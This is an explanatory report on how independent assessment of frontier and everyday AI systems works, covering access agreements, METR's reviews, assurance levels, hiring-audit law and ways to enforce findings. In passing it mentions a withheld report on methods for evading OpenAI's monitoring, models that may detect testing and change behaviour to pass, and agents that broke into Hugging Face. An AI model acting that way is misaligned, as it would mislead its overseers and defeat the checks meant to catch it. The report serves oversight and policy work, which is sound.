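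OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information and that nobody lost a job for raising safety concerns. It told the Wall Street Journal that an internal investigation had confirmed the violations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

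Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three did, and the three say nobody told them either. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but so far it has not, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. The effect on other employees is harder to observe, because someone who decides not to mention a problem leaves no record.

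On either account, the missing clause is a written list of what staff may tell assessors. It would have made the rule clear if the three did break one, and protected them if they did not. OpenAI's approved list of employees provides some of this clarity and protection, but it also lets managers see exactly who has been talking. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff. An agreement should allow such interviews and forbid retaliation for anything said within the agreed scope. It should also require the developer to give an outside arbiter written reasons if it dismisses one of the assessors' contacts during a review.

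### A review that METR published twice

METR's work on one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how these clauses operate in practice. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that other fields were also safe for now because AI research would probably be among the first to be automated.

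METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether Anthropic clearly explained its evidence for each major claim, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it based on everything METR knew. For this assessment, METR received a private supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

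The main evidence was the survey of sixteen employees, and it was weak. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so all sixteen could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent. Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, but not the people who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly.

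METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it shared two versions. The original reviews the report as it stood, and the updated one allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, including to the miscounted answer. METR (2026) advises readers to use the original. Publishing both was a good decision, because readers of the updated version alone would not have learned about the error that an outsider had found.

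In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. A simple pass or fail would have hidden this combination of findings, which is uncomfortable for a developer.

Anthropic made no redactions to the review, but it had a general right to veto publication, which METR accepted because the process was a pilot. A veto distorts the record even if every published review is left intact, because readers don't see the reviews that were blocked. METR's one protection was permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared. Every agreement should include at least this permission.

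### Redactions and reports for different readers

METR and Redwood accepted worse terms for a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose where it had done so. Readers therefore could not tell whether a passage was short because the problem was small or because OpenAI had redacted much of it.

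Some secrecy is legitimate. The full report contained working methods for evading OpenAI's monitoring, and publishing them would have helped attackers. The usual solution is tiered reporting, in which each reader gets as much detail as they need and can keep safe. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, a designating body would receive every full report. The current voluntary agreements have no equivalent, so the only reader of the full text is the company it describes. The board of a multi-stakeholder body could take on this role by choosing two or three security-vetted members to read the full report and confirm that the public version is a fair summary.

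A short statement about redactions also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR still removed some context without marking each gap. They recommend that detailed reports appear at least quarterly and that the evaluator state whether redactions affect its conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, provided the public was told that a review had taken place. This might persuade nervous developers to take part, but it would be most useful to those with the most to hide.

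The agreement should also limit how long a developer can delay publication, because a developer that can postpone it until after its next release has most of the benefits of a veto. Thirty days to fix a security hole is reasonable. After that, the evaluator should be able to publish everything except the details an attacker would need.

### When the developer says no

In the current agreements, the developer makes the final decision on most requests. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers should have to grant any relevant request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they must share with the evaluator. This would discourage refusals made with little thought, but a developer determined to refuse could still do so.

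The arbitration authority that Kalkar and colleagues propose would have to work quickly to be useful, because leading developers release new models so often. A standing arbitrator, vetted in advance, could review the disputed material privately and decide within a week. The arbitrator could also order limited access to a training record, on the terms used in American patent cases. There, experts may read an opponent's source code on a secured computer, but they cannot take copies and somebody logs each inspection. So far, no public account of the Anthropic or OpenAI agreements mentions an arbitrator.

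The evaluator can also report, without anyone's permission, that the evidence is insufficient. METR's review shows that this can be a finding rather than an admission of failure. In its two reports on OpenAI, Apollo will likewise list the questions it could not assess. To make such a finding useful, the evaluator has to give the reason, because the reason determines who has to act. If the developer refused access, it can reverse that decision. If time ran out, the next agreement can allow more time. If no reliable test exists, access will not help and somebody has to fund research to develop one.

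A developer that expects a verdict of "unsafe" would prefer "insufficient evidence", and it can get that verdict by withholding data. Therefore, if a developer refuses to share data and does not explain why, the agreement should treat its claim as unsupported and require this to be stated next to the claim in the public report.

### The security objection

Developers are right that access creates risks. An outsider who sees enough of the probabilities a model assigns to words can work out parts of its design. An outsider who can switch off the model's safety filters could misuse it, or have their password stolen by someone who would. People who assess several companies may also pass ideas from one to another without meaning to.

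Embedding answers part of this objection, because sensitive material can stay in the building. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed there. Developers can also restrict each account to what the work requires, log its use and cut it off quickly. But some of these controls conflict with independence. An interview isn't private if an escort is present, and a company that screens an assessor's notes learns what the assessor suspects. The agreement could require escorts to wait outside during interviews and a third party to hold the notes.

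Secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer, may eventually let an evaluator run a confidential test on a developer's confidential model without either side revealing its secrets. Only the agreed result would come out. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) shows that this work is at an early stage. A 2024 demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of a frontier model and five rows of public data in place of a secret biosecurity test. The secure computation took just over a minute. A later exercise used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, and hid the evaluator's prompts from Google, but the partners published only the method, not a score. For now, a locked room is more practical for deep access.

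Evaluators also take on risks. A court can order them to hand over their records, as one ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. They may also fear being sued over a critical finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend a contractual safe harbour for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and explicit protection for whistleblowers.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

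A contract protects only the people who sign it. Students, journalists and hobbyists find many faults by trying something unexpected on an ordinary account, which may break the developer's terms of service. The company can then close the account or threaten legal action. The researchers who signed the 2024 open letter wanted protection against both, because a promise not to sue does little for somebody who has lost access halfway through a study.

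In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into the trustworthiness of AI from the rules on copy protection, largely because the obstacles to that research came from companies' control of their own services. Developers could remove many of these obstacles with a standing promise to permit research by anyone who avoids private data, does no damage and reports dangerous faults before publishing them. They could also let a researcher appeal to someone outside the company before closing the researcher's account. A developer's promise would not bind a hospital or bank that uses the model, so researchers would need separate permission to test those organisations' systems.

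The EU has gone furthest towards making access a duty. Its code of practice asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under the code, "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the drafters did not specify what each involves in practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but a developer's lawyers could propose a narrower interpretation.

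The code also covers models already on the market. Signatories are to give some independent evaluators access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to those models' reasoning, and to publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators if they follow rules on matters such as private data and responsible disclosure. This is the closest thing to a safe harbour in force for foundation models, but it protects only applicants whom the developer accepts.

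The AI Act backs the code by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission chooses its experts, to implementing rules. Those rules will determine whether "independent experts" means a handful of technical institutes or a wider group. Civil society groups should press for the rules to require a public call for experts and exclude anyone with recent commercial ties to the developer.

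### Whether community bodies can get any of this access

No community body is among the assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced. One reason is expertise, since a patients' group could do little with a model's internal signals. But much of what community bodies want to know requires less access than AL1. A group testing whether a transcription model mishears African American speakers more often than others needs plenty of free queries, the developer's standing instructions, and a promise that the same version will stay available long enough to retest. None of this exposes a trade secret, so a developer that refuses it on security grounds is probably giving the wrong reason.

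The group's recordings of medical appointments are also private, and it may not want a developer to keep them or train on them. Tools that hide an evaluator's prompts from the developer could therefore matter more to patients than to a professional laboratory. Speech tests on a modest model would be a more realistic early use of these tools than biosecurity tests on a frontier model.

A community body could put deeper questions to an embedded team. It might ask METR or Apollo to find out whether a developer had seen the speech errors in its own tests and released the model anyway. The team would search the internal records and publish an answer, or say that the developer had refused to provide one. Nobody from the patients' group would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, so its representatives could discuss the answer freely with the people they represent. This would pose almost no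 security risk to the developer, but it would take up the assessors' time, and Apollo's agreement, with its four fixed claims, does not provide for this work. A multi-stakeholder body negotiating the next agreement could ask for a share of the team's hours, perhaps a tenth, to be reserved for outside questions.

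## Carrying out assessments that can be relied on

Two teams with the same access can reach opposite conclusions if they ask different questions, test different versions of a system or decide what counts as a pass only after testing. Working in a fixed order prevents much of this. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a tutoring product that a company builds on a frontier model and sells to schools. They explain who should assign and pay the assessor but do not work through the tests, so the following tests and numbers are illustrative.

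### Assessing a school tutor

An assessment needs a question specific enough to test, such as whether version 4.2 of the tutor explains fractions correctly to 11-year-olds, and whether it does so equally well for pupils who are still learning English. "Is the tutor safe?" is too vague. The assessor then sets what Kalkar and colleagues call an evaluation boundary, which specifies the version and its components, the permitted uses, the people affected, the decisions that a human makes, the safeguards under review and anything the review leaves out. If teachers mark the work and the tutor only explains it, a good result is not evidence about whether the tutor should give grades. The result also doesn't apply to a school that uses the same product in Spanish.

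Before testing, the assessor records the methods, the evidence needed and the pass mark, ideally after asking teachers and parents which mistakes matter most. Otherwise the assessor could easily find a fault by chance. If an assessor makes 20 independent comparisons between groups of pupils, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent, even if the tutor treats everyone alike. The assessor can still follow up unexpected results, but the report should separate planned tests from later exploration.

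The plan should also set how many questions each group gets. Suppose teachers write 400 questions and the tutor explains 20 of them wrongly, an error rate of 5 per cent. If the questions are a fair sample, the true rate is probably between 3 and 8 per cent. But if only 50 questions are phrased as an English learner would phrase them, and the tutor gets five of those wrong, the true rate for these pupils could be from about 4 to 21 per cent, so the assessor couldn't tell whether the tutor was worse for them. Small groups therefore need more questions than their share of the school would give them.

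The assessor next chooses a method. A set of questions can show whether the tutor's explanations are correct, but finding out whether pupils learn from them requires comparing classes. Tests for severe risks have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that a test of what a model knows about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to help make a weapon. The assessor should also keep the questions secret, because a developer could train the model on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive data among the questions so that an auditor can later detect whether a model has learned from them.

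During testing, the assessor checks that the tutor being tested has the same instructions and filters as the one used in classrooms. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the assessor asks each question several times and varies the wording. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeating a developer's tests often shows that small changes in a prompt alter the result, or that the original scoring was faulty. A second assessor should at least recheck results close to the pass mark.

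The assessor reports what passed, what failed and what they could not determine, with the evidence for each conclusion. They may be unable to determine much, because the tutoring company may know little about how the developer trained the model. Public bodies have the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete data on time.

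For each fault, the assessor should state in the report what evidence would show that the company has fixed it. The assessor then tests the fix and anything else it might have affected, since a change that helps English learners could make the explanations worse for other pupils. Faults that the company disputes or does not fix stay on the record.

When the developer replaces the tutor's underlying model, a fresh review is needed, but repeating the full assessment every two months would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how fast each thing changes. An auditor might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor the system's behaviour continuously. For the tutor, the assessor could run a changing set of 100 questions every week and suspend the finding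 if the error rate rose above an agreed limit. Experts have not agreed on how big a change should trigger a full reassessment, so the assessment plan has to specify its own threshold.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assessor who checks only the tutor largely has to trust the developer of the underlying model. For audits of the developer itself, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These cover access, as the levels AL1 to AL3 do, but also time, methods and the company's management. A higher AAL means that readers can rely more on the audit's conclusion. It does not mean that the company is safer, since an auditor could establish with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

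| Level | What the auditor needs | What a good result justifies believing | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents | The system has no glaring faults | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
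| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals; samples of training records; interviews across departments | The company does what it says in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
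| AAL-4, very high | Continuous work by several independent teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident records; hardware checks | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of tests that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, confirms that customers are using the same model, and asks staff whether they followed the release rules in practice.

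The higher levels also help prevent assessors from judging a company only by its safest product. A developer has many versions of its models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards or wider permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally at OpenAI, so even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public chatbot would not have covered them.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which they thought might be achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027, but only with heavy investment. Their cost figures are rough estimates, and several of the co-authors work for organisations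 that carry out assessments.

By December, practice varied widely. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has roughly the time and access to staff that AAL-2 requires. To reach that level, it would also have to repeat some of Anthropic's tests and confirm that the models it examined were the ones in use. By contrast, NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, which falls short even of AAL-1. Both arrangements can be called "independently assessed", so an announcement that uses the phrase should also name the level.

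### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms

Even an audit carried out at the highest level can address the wrong question. Most American laws and bills on outside assessment of frontier developers cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum likewise concentrates on models close to thresholds for severe harm.

The best argument for this focus is that some harms, such as an epidemic, are irreversible, whereas a school can replace a bad tutor and teach fractions again. Courts and school authorities can also deal with many everyday harms without knowing much about AI, but very few people can test whether a model would help to make a pathogen. It makes sense to use those people where a mistake would do the most harm.

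Kalkar and colleagues reply that everyday harms are already happening and are far more common. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. These organisations need to know what happens when staff and customers use a system, and they cannot learn this from tests of the model alone. The survey figure indicates how many organisations could use such evidence, but it does not measure how much harm their AI does. Kalkar and colleagues fear that investment will produce a field "highly capable of answering developers' questions" but of little use to a school or hospital. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, also warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people.

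Brundage and colleagues take a position between these two. Their audits would cover false medical information and emotional dependence on chatbots as well as weapons, but not gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. They compared their categories with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found that the categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This offers limited reassurance, because the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. It would probably not include an AI tutor that taught English learners slightly worse than other pupils for a year.

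The scope of an assessment largely determines which stakeholders can contribute. To test for biological weapons risk, the assessor needs biologists, security specialists and perhaps officials with secret intelligence. Parents have as much to lose as anybody else but no special evidence to offer. To assess an AI tutor, the assessor needs pupils, teachers and parents, who know things the developer doesn't, and the school authority, which will act on the result. Founders who promise community bodies a seat and then limit assessments to weapons leave those bodies little to do except advise on safeguards. They can contribute there because a filter that blocks questions about viruses also affects biology students and patients.

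Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need an independent assessment by looking at several things:

- how severe the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it;
- whether the system uses sensitive data;
- how much it does without a human;
- how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are;
- whether people can challenge its decisions;
- whether an existing authority can already assess it.

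A model that could help make a pathogen qualifies on severity alone. The tutor may qualify because it affects many children and handles their data. One body's remit can therefore cover both kinds of risk. The dispute is then about the budget. A mixed board would do well to reserve a share for each kind, because catastrophic risks could easily take up the whole budget after a frightening incident.

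### New York City's hiring-audit law

An assessment of everyday harm can also be too narrow in scope, as it was in New York City. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, becoming the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses a tool covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

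The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. An auditor can meet this requirement without checking how the tool treats disabled applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also does not require employers to act on a disparity.

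For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent). According to *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, a guide by the compliance vendor FairNow, New York City's law covers a tool only if its score is the sole or most important criterion or overrides a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, does not use such a tool, or has decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for more than the score.

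Some of the silence was probably non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), another compliance guide, reports that the state comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city's enforcement agency had found one. Even full compliance might not have helped applicants much. *New Research*, by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, says that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the published notices and audits.

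The law would have been more useful if it had required employers that considered their tools exempt to publish a short explanation. An employer that used a hiring tool but published neither an audit nor an explanation would then clearly be breaking the law, and researchers could check the reasons other employers gave. A rule for school tutors should include the same requirement, or companies will say their products only assist teachers.

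### Too few assessors, with similar backgrounds

Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the assessment field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Meanwhile, leading developers release a new model about every two months.

As a rough illustration, if six developers each make six releases a year, and each assessment takes five people six weeks, the 36 assessments would take 1,080 person-weeks. At 45 working weeks a year, the releases alone would need 24 full-time staff.

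The figure of 24 people assumes that they never wait for a model and can move freely between developers. If each developer had its own team of five, to protect its secrets, the total would be 30. Short notice is a harder problem to fix. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Fitting the same work into two weeks would take 15 people per assessment instead of five, and extra staff cannot speed up a test that has to run for a month.

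Assessing everyday uses would add far more work. If 1,000 products like the tutor each needed two people for three weeks a year, assessors would need another 133 full-time staff. Many of them could be teachers or social researchers rather than specialists in frontier models, so the two kinds of work would only partly draw on the same people. Money is probably not the main constraint on testing frontier releases. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate for AAL-1, all 36 assessments would cost about $11 million to $22 million a year, which the developers could easily afford.

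The specialists who do exist often know the people they assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. It says the two groups share professional networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks, which could produce a "monoculture". METR's own disclosures give this some support. According to NPR, METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR says it has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

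Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, thinks some overlap is unavoidable because people with the right expertise will have met during their careers. That is surely true of a small field, and nobody has shown that these friendships led METR to miss or soften a finding. The shared outlook is harder to guard against than the friendships. An evaluator can step aside from a friend's project, but if nearly everybody in the field considers the same few dangers important, a replacement will probably run the same tests.

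### Methods that are not yet reliable

More assessors would not make the tests more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results are less certain for several agents working together than for a single model. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute over scope, because those who worry about catastrophe have to predict rare events from artificial tests, while those who worry about everyday harm have to measure a model, a product and a classroom at once.

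NPR reports that evaluators also worry about models becoming more aware of being tested and changing their behaviour to pass. If they do, good test results will overstate how well they behave in use. Records of real use would help to correct this, but they arrive only after release. They may also become less reliable, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

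Testing still has some value. Mallen also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue goals beyond the task. And a test result that reveals a fault is generally more reliable than one that reveals none. If the tutor explains fractions wrongly in a test, it can give wrong explanations, whatever else the test failed to measure.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a standards body separate the questions assessors can already answer from those that still lack a reliable method, and at first turn only the answerable ones into requirements. This would stop assessors from certifying things they cannot measure, but it could also lead them to focus on whatever is easiest to count. For example, a check on arithmetic errors could become compulsory years before a check on whether pupils grow too dependent on the tutor. The standards body should therefore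 publish the questions it has postponed, so that funders and researchers know where methods are missing.

### Certification, proficiency tests and mixed teams

Forensic laboratories test their analysts with cases whose answers the examiner already knows. Kalkar and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluators, preferably with test cases hidden among real ones so that evaluators don't make a special effort. An examiner might plant 12 wrong explanations in a copy of the tutor, then count how many an assessor finds and how many correct explanations the assessor wrongly flags. This would show which assessors are careful, which can't be judged from a good reputation or a computer science degree. Assessors could still do well on this test even if finding wrong explanations is not the right way to judge a tutor.

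Certification would turn such results into a credential that buyers could recognise. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a general qualification for evaluators, with specialisms by sector or region and regular renewal. One example they follow, a qualification for privacy professionals, requires renewal every two years. There are currently no agreed criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. If evaluators from today's small circle write the first examination, it may favour candidates who share their view of which risks matter and keep out people with other backgrounds. The certifying body should have examiners from outside the field and offer a cheaper, narrower certificate for someone who assesses only classroom tools.

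Mixed teams address a shared outlook more directly, and they also ease the shortage. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists where needed. The tutor's lead assessor could hire a mathematics teacher, a specialist in language learning and an engineer who knows the underlying model. The team benefits from this variety only if the teacher helps write the plan, because a teacher who joins after the engineer has chosen the questions can only comment on the answers.

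*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers such teams a practical method for examining how an organisation built and uses a system, as well as what the system produces. It includes interview questions for everyone from the organisation's leaders to end users and affected communities, and a rubric for comparing each stage of the work with good practice. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found it usable in both settings, and it revealed problems specific to each system. The evidence is thin, since they ran both trials themselves, but a small assessor could adopt the interview questions immediately.

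To find out whether a method works, someone has to compare its predictions with what happens later. American nuclear regulators expect engineers to check computer models of reactor accidents against experimental data. AI assessors could do something similar quite cheaply. The tutor's assessor predicted an error rate of between 3 and 8 per cent. After six months, a different team could count the mistakes in a random sample of real lessons, with the pupils' names removed. If assessors published their predictions next to the later counts, schools could see whose forecasts had been accurate before relying on a new one.

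## Giving findings consequences

A school can stop using an AI tutor that gets a bad report. It is less clear who should act on a bad report about a frontier model. If an evaluator showed that an unreleased model could reliably break into hospital networks, the developer might well delay the release, but as of December 2026 no American law on frontier models gave anyone else the power to require a delay.

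The table lists seven ways to make a finding count, from weakest to strongest.

| Means | Who acts on a bad finding | What the developer stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Customers, journalists and investors | Reputation and perhaps sales |
| Voluntary pledge | The developer's own managers and board | Credibility |
| Contract | The other party, through an arbitrator or court | Money, or the right to proceed |
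| Purchasing and insurance conditions | Buyers and insurers | Sales, or affordable cover |
| Legal advantage for verified companies | Judges and juries | Help with its defence in a lawsuit |
| Compulsory assessment | A regulator or attorney general | Fines |
| Power to halt a release | A government | Income from the model |

The order is rough, because a contract with a good arbitrator can bind a company more tightly than a law with small fines.

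### Publicity

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, Microsoft's for 20.8 per cent and that of Face++, a Chinese company, for 34.5 per cent. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 per cent for IBM, 1.5 per cent for Microsoft and 4 per cent for Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of about 31 and 23 per cent for the same group.

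Two unnamed companies are a small comparison group, and the three named companies may already have been working on the problem. Still, the pattern suggests that naming a company can lead it to change its product quickly. It probably helped that other researchers could run the same test and that customers could compare rival programs. Findings about frontier models often lack these advantages. Outsiders cannot repeat a test that relied on a developer's internal logs, and a hospital that has built its records system around one model cannot easily switch.

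Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a published record gives no accountability unless it can lead to a correction or a sanction. They still put publication first, because a developer can start publishing next week without anyone's agreement. A contract that lets an outsider stop the developer would come next, followed by a law.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred pledges. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. In September the Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework for these reviews, which was still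 confidential. Unless the framework is published, a developer that breaks its pledge is unlikely to lose credibility, because the public doesn't know what it promised.

In the accord of 29 September, which is at least public, the six companies undertook to work with an outside auditor, monitor risks and set up internal controls. After a bad finding, the company's own teams deal with the risk and an independent committee of its board oversees the response (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*), but nobody outside the company has to act.

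One advantage of the accord is that the companies can hire auditors now, while legislation may take years. The joint promise also reduces each developer's fear that it might fall behind its rivals if it alone accepted audits. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only later.

However, the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could also audit them and call itself independent.

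Some state legislators want a more demanding pledge. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws call on developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, which third parties could verify. They say the framework should not replace legislation. The White House accord will do more harm than good if Congress treats it as a reason to do nothing further.

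### The International Accord on factory safety

Clothing brands have accepted much tighter obligations without a law requiring them. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but factory managers ordered people back to work. Commercial auditors had visited factories in the building, but none of their reports had led anyone to close it.

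Within weeks, brands began signing a five-year contract with two global union federations and their Bangladeshi affiliates. More than 200 brands eventually joined this Accord, which covered over 1,600 factories and about two million workers. Brands and unions had equal numbers on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. Four labour-rights groups signed as witnesses. The contract worked like this:

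1. Engineers who answered to the Accord, and not to the factory or any one brand, inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards.
2. The Accord published their report with a repair plan and deadlines.
3. The factory owner made the repairs. The brands that bought from the factory had to make sure that it could afford them, for example by lending money or paying more for clothes.
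4. If an owner refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from that factory.
5. If a brand failed to do its part, a union could take it to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The unions used the last step in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused both of failing to get their suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs.

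Engineers found more than 100,000 hazards. By the time the first contract ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the initial inspections, and more than 100 factories had lost the right to supply the Accord's brands. In 2021 brands and unions signed a successor, the International Accord, which has since expanded to Pakistan.

It is uncertain how much of this progress came from the binding contract. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in which unions did not have an equal vote. When it closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. But both schemes reported their own results, and some factories supplied members of both. The Alliance also had to match a stricter competitor, so its record does not show that a weaker scheme would have done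 as well on its own.

### What AI lacks

Any of the brands might have had clothes in the rubble of the Rana Plaza disaster, and refusing to act was hard to defend in public. The AI break-ins of 2026 alarmed experts and led to the September pledges, but there were no reported deaths.

Garment workers also had unions that could sign a contract, tell inspectors which exits managers had locked, and bring a case. Most people harmed by a model have no such organisation. Nurses, teachers and journalists do have unions, so an agreement about AI in their workplaces is more plausible than one on behalf of all users.

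The greatest difference is in buying power. A few hundred brands bought from thousands of factories and could move their orders elsewhere, whereas a few AI developers sell to millions of customers. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) observes that car makers can demand extensive certificates from their suppliers, but small European companies usually have to accept an AI developer's terms or go without the model. AI also has no equivalent of a building code. Engineers can usually agree on whether a column will hold, but an arbitrator would struggle to choose between two evaluators who disagreed about whether a model was deceiving them.

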